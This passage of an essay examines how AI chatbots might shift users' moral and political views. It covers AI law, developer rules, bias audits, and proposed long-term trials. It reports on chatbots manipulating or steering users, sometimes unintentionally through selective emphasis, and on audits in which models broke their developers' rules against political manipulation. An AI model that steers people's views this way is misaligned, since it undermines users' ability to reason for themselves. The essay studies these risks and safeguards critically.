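The AI Act also bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The ban applies whether the distortion is the aim or only the effect, so it could cover some influence that nobody planned. It would probably not cover a chatbot that gives both sides of a family dilemma and spends slightly longer on one. A court would need to find a manipulative technique and actual or likely significant harm, and a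 single answer would provide little evidence of either.

OpenAI's document is also its framework under California's law on frontier AI. The law's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A gradual change in moral views is not a single incident, and its losses would be hard to measure in dollars.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February, assesses evidence but sets no thresholds. It concluded that AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, and that people have used AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely. The contests with debaters have since made the first finding out of date. The second is still consistent with the low reply rates and small effects that researchers found in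 the field. The report also discusses risks to human autonomy, including overreliance on AI, so it comes closer to covering unintended influence than the companies' thresholds do.

### The view that institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations will set the pace at which society changes. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that such bottlenecks exist in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published with the Knight First Amendment Institute. For example, an AI might design a drug in a day, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues start from this bottleneck and ask how to reform the trials.

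If they are right, a sudden jump in models' abilities would not change society's values just as suddenly. A persuasive chatbot still has to find people willing to listen, and a new opinion has to pass through families, parties, courts and elections before it changes much. The campaign chatbots that 98% of voters ignored had trouble finding willing listeners.

The argument is less reassuring about assistants that people already use. A hospital has to change its procedures before it can rely on AI, but the woman with the frail mother only has to open an app. When the company replaces the model, she gets the new one automatically. Institutions would slow the effects of her changed views on laws and customs, but they would do much less to slow the change itself.

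Kapoor and colleagues describe resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. For chatbot influence, resilience might mean independent news, several competing models, and institutions that can reverse bad decisions. These would help against both deliberate manipulation and unintended bias, because they don't depend on identifying someone responsible. They take years to build, though, so the argument for starting now is stronger if AI progress may be fast.

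### Published rules and tests for bias

Some developers' rules for their models cover more than their safety frameworks do. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to steer users towards an agenda of their own, including through selective emphasis. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to protect people's ability to reason for themselves. It says that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This is the worry about correlated shifts, and the rule applies even if nobody is trying to manipulate users.

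Models don't always follow the rules their developers publish. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against those rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed its constitution 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's rules but did worse on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation. These models are now old, and the audit measured their answers, not their effects on users. It still shows that publishing rules lets outsiders check whether models follow them.

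Developers also run more specific tests for political bias. In November 2025 Anthropic published one that uses pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a policy and one for an essay attacking it. A grading model compares how thoroughly and willingly the chatbot answers each request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated both sides evenly in 94% of pairs, compared with 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. Each company designed its own test and graded the answers with its own models, so a bias shared by the grader and the chatbot could go unnoticed.

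The same method could detect the lean in the opening example. A tester would ask the chatbot to help explain to a brother why the woman should take the job, then to help explain why she should stay, and compare the answers across hundreds of such pairs. But someone would first have to think of testing for views on family duty, which no party campaigns on. The tests also can't show whether the answers change people's views, since even a balanced answer can persuade someone who had heard only one side.

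Safeguards against emotional dependence could limit the trust that Barnes expected companions to gain. OpenAI tells GPT-6 Astra not to encourage dependent relationships with users of any age. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor on tests of whether it handles emotional reliance properly with users under 18. But doing well on difficult test conversations doesn't show that users rely on it less.

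OpenAI prefers to address manipulation through monitoring, which has caught some influence operations. Nobody knows how many it has missed, and it works best against coordinated misuse, which leaves traces such as linked accounts. It would not reveal a slant in a chatbot's ordinary advice unless someone also compared the answers. Telling a model to use only accurate arguments made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but accurate answers can still favour one side.

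### Measuring users' views over time

Only long-term measurement would show whether any of these safeguards protects people's views. A developer could randomly assign consenting users to different versions of a model for a year and survey them on moral and political questions before, during and after. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

16 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²

where *s* is the standard deviation of people's answers and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. In the UBI experiment, *s* was about 30 points on a 0–100 scale. Detecting a one-point difference would therefore take about 14,400 people per group, and detecting half a point would take four times as many. Academics would struggle to pay for that, but 57,600 people is less than one in 20,000 of OpenAI's weekly users.

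Such a trial would cover both deliberate and unintended influence, because it measures the effect whatever its cause. It would miss any bias that all the versions shared, so it would need to give some users a rival company's model. The eight-week UBI experiment is the closest anyone has come to such a trial, and it shows that people will tolerate repeated surveys. Companies have reasons to avoid running longer trials, since a bad result could bring lawsuits and users may not want a chatbot company to keep records of their moral views. An independent body could hold the survey answers and give the company only the averages.

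### Whether a chatbot can be neutral

No chatbot can be neutral on every moral question, which is a philosophical objection to all rules about balance. If it gives both sides of the woman's dilemma equal space, it implies that they are about equally strong, which some people would deny. If it refuses to discuss the dilemma, she loses help that might have led her to a better decision. And few people want a balanced answer on whether slavery was wrong, so the developer has to make a moral judgement about which questions are open.

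Anthropic largely accepts this. It acknowledges there is no agreed definition of political bias, and it asks Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Claude can still call slavery wrong, because there is a moral consensus on that. Where ethical traditions disagree, Anthropic's constitution for Claude says it should favour cooperation and terms that a wide range of people could accept. OpenAI's response relies more on user choice. It wants its models to be objective by default and lets users adjust the models' personality and style.

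Relying on consensus makes a chatbot less likely to push an eccentric view, but consensus has often been wrong, as it was about slavery for centuries. A model that followed consensus closely could also make people less likely to consider ideas that are unpopular but correct. Letting users choose between chatbots avoids imposing one company's view on everyone, but many will choose the one that agrees with them.

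The objection shows that developers cannot remove every lean, but not that all leans are equally worrying. A company can tell people which way its model tends to lean and let outsiders test this. Companies can also make different choices, so that their leans partly cancel out. If regulators instead made every developer use the same list of open questions and the same test of balance, any mistake in that neutrality standard would push the users of every chatbot in the same direction.
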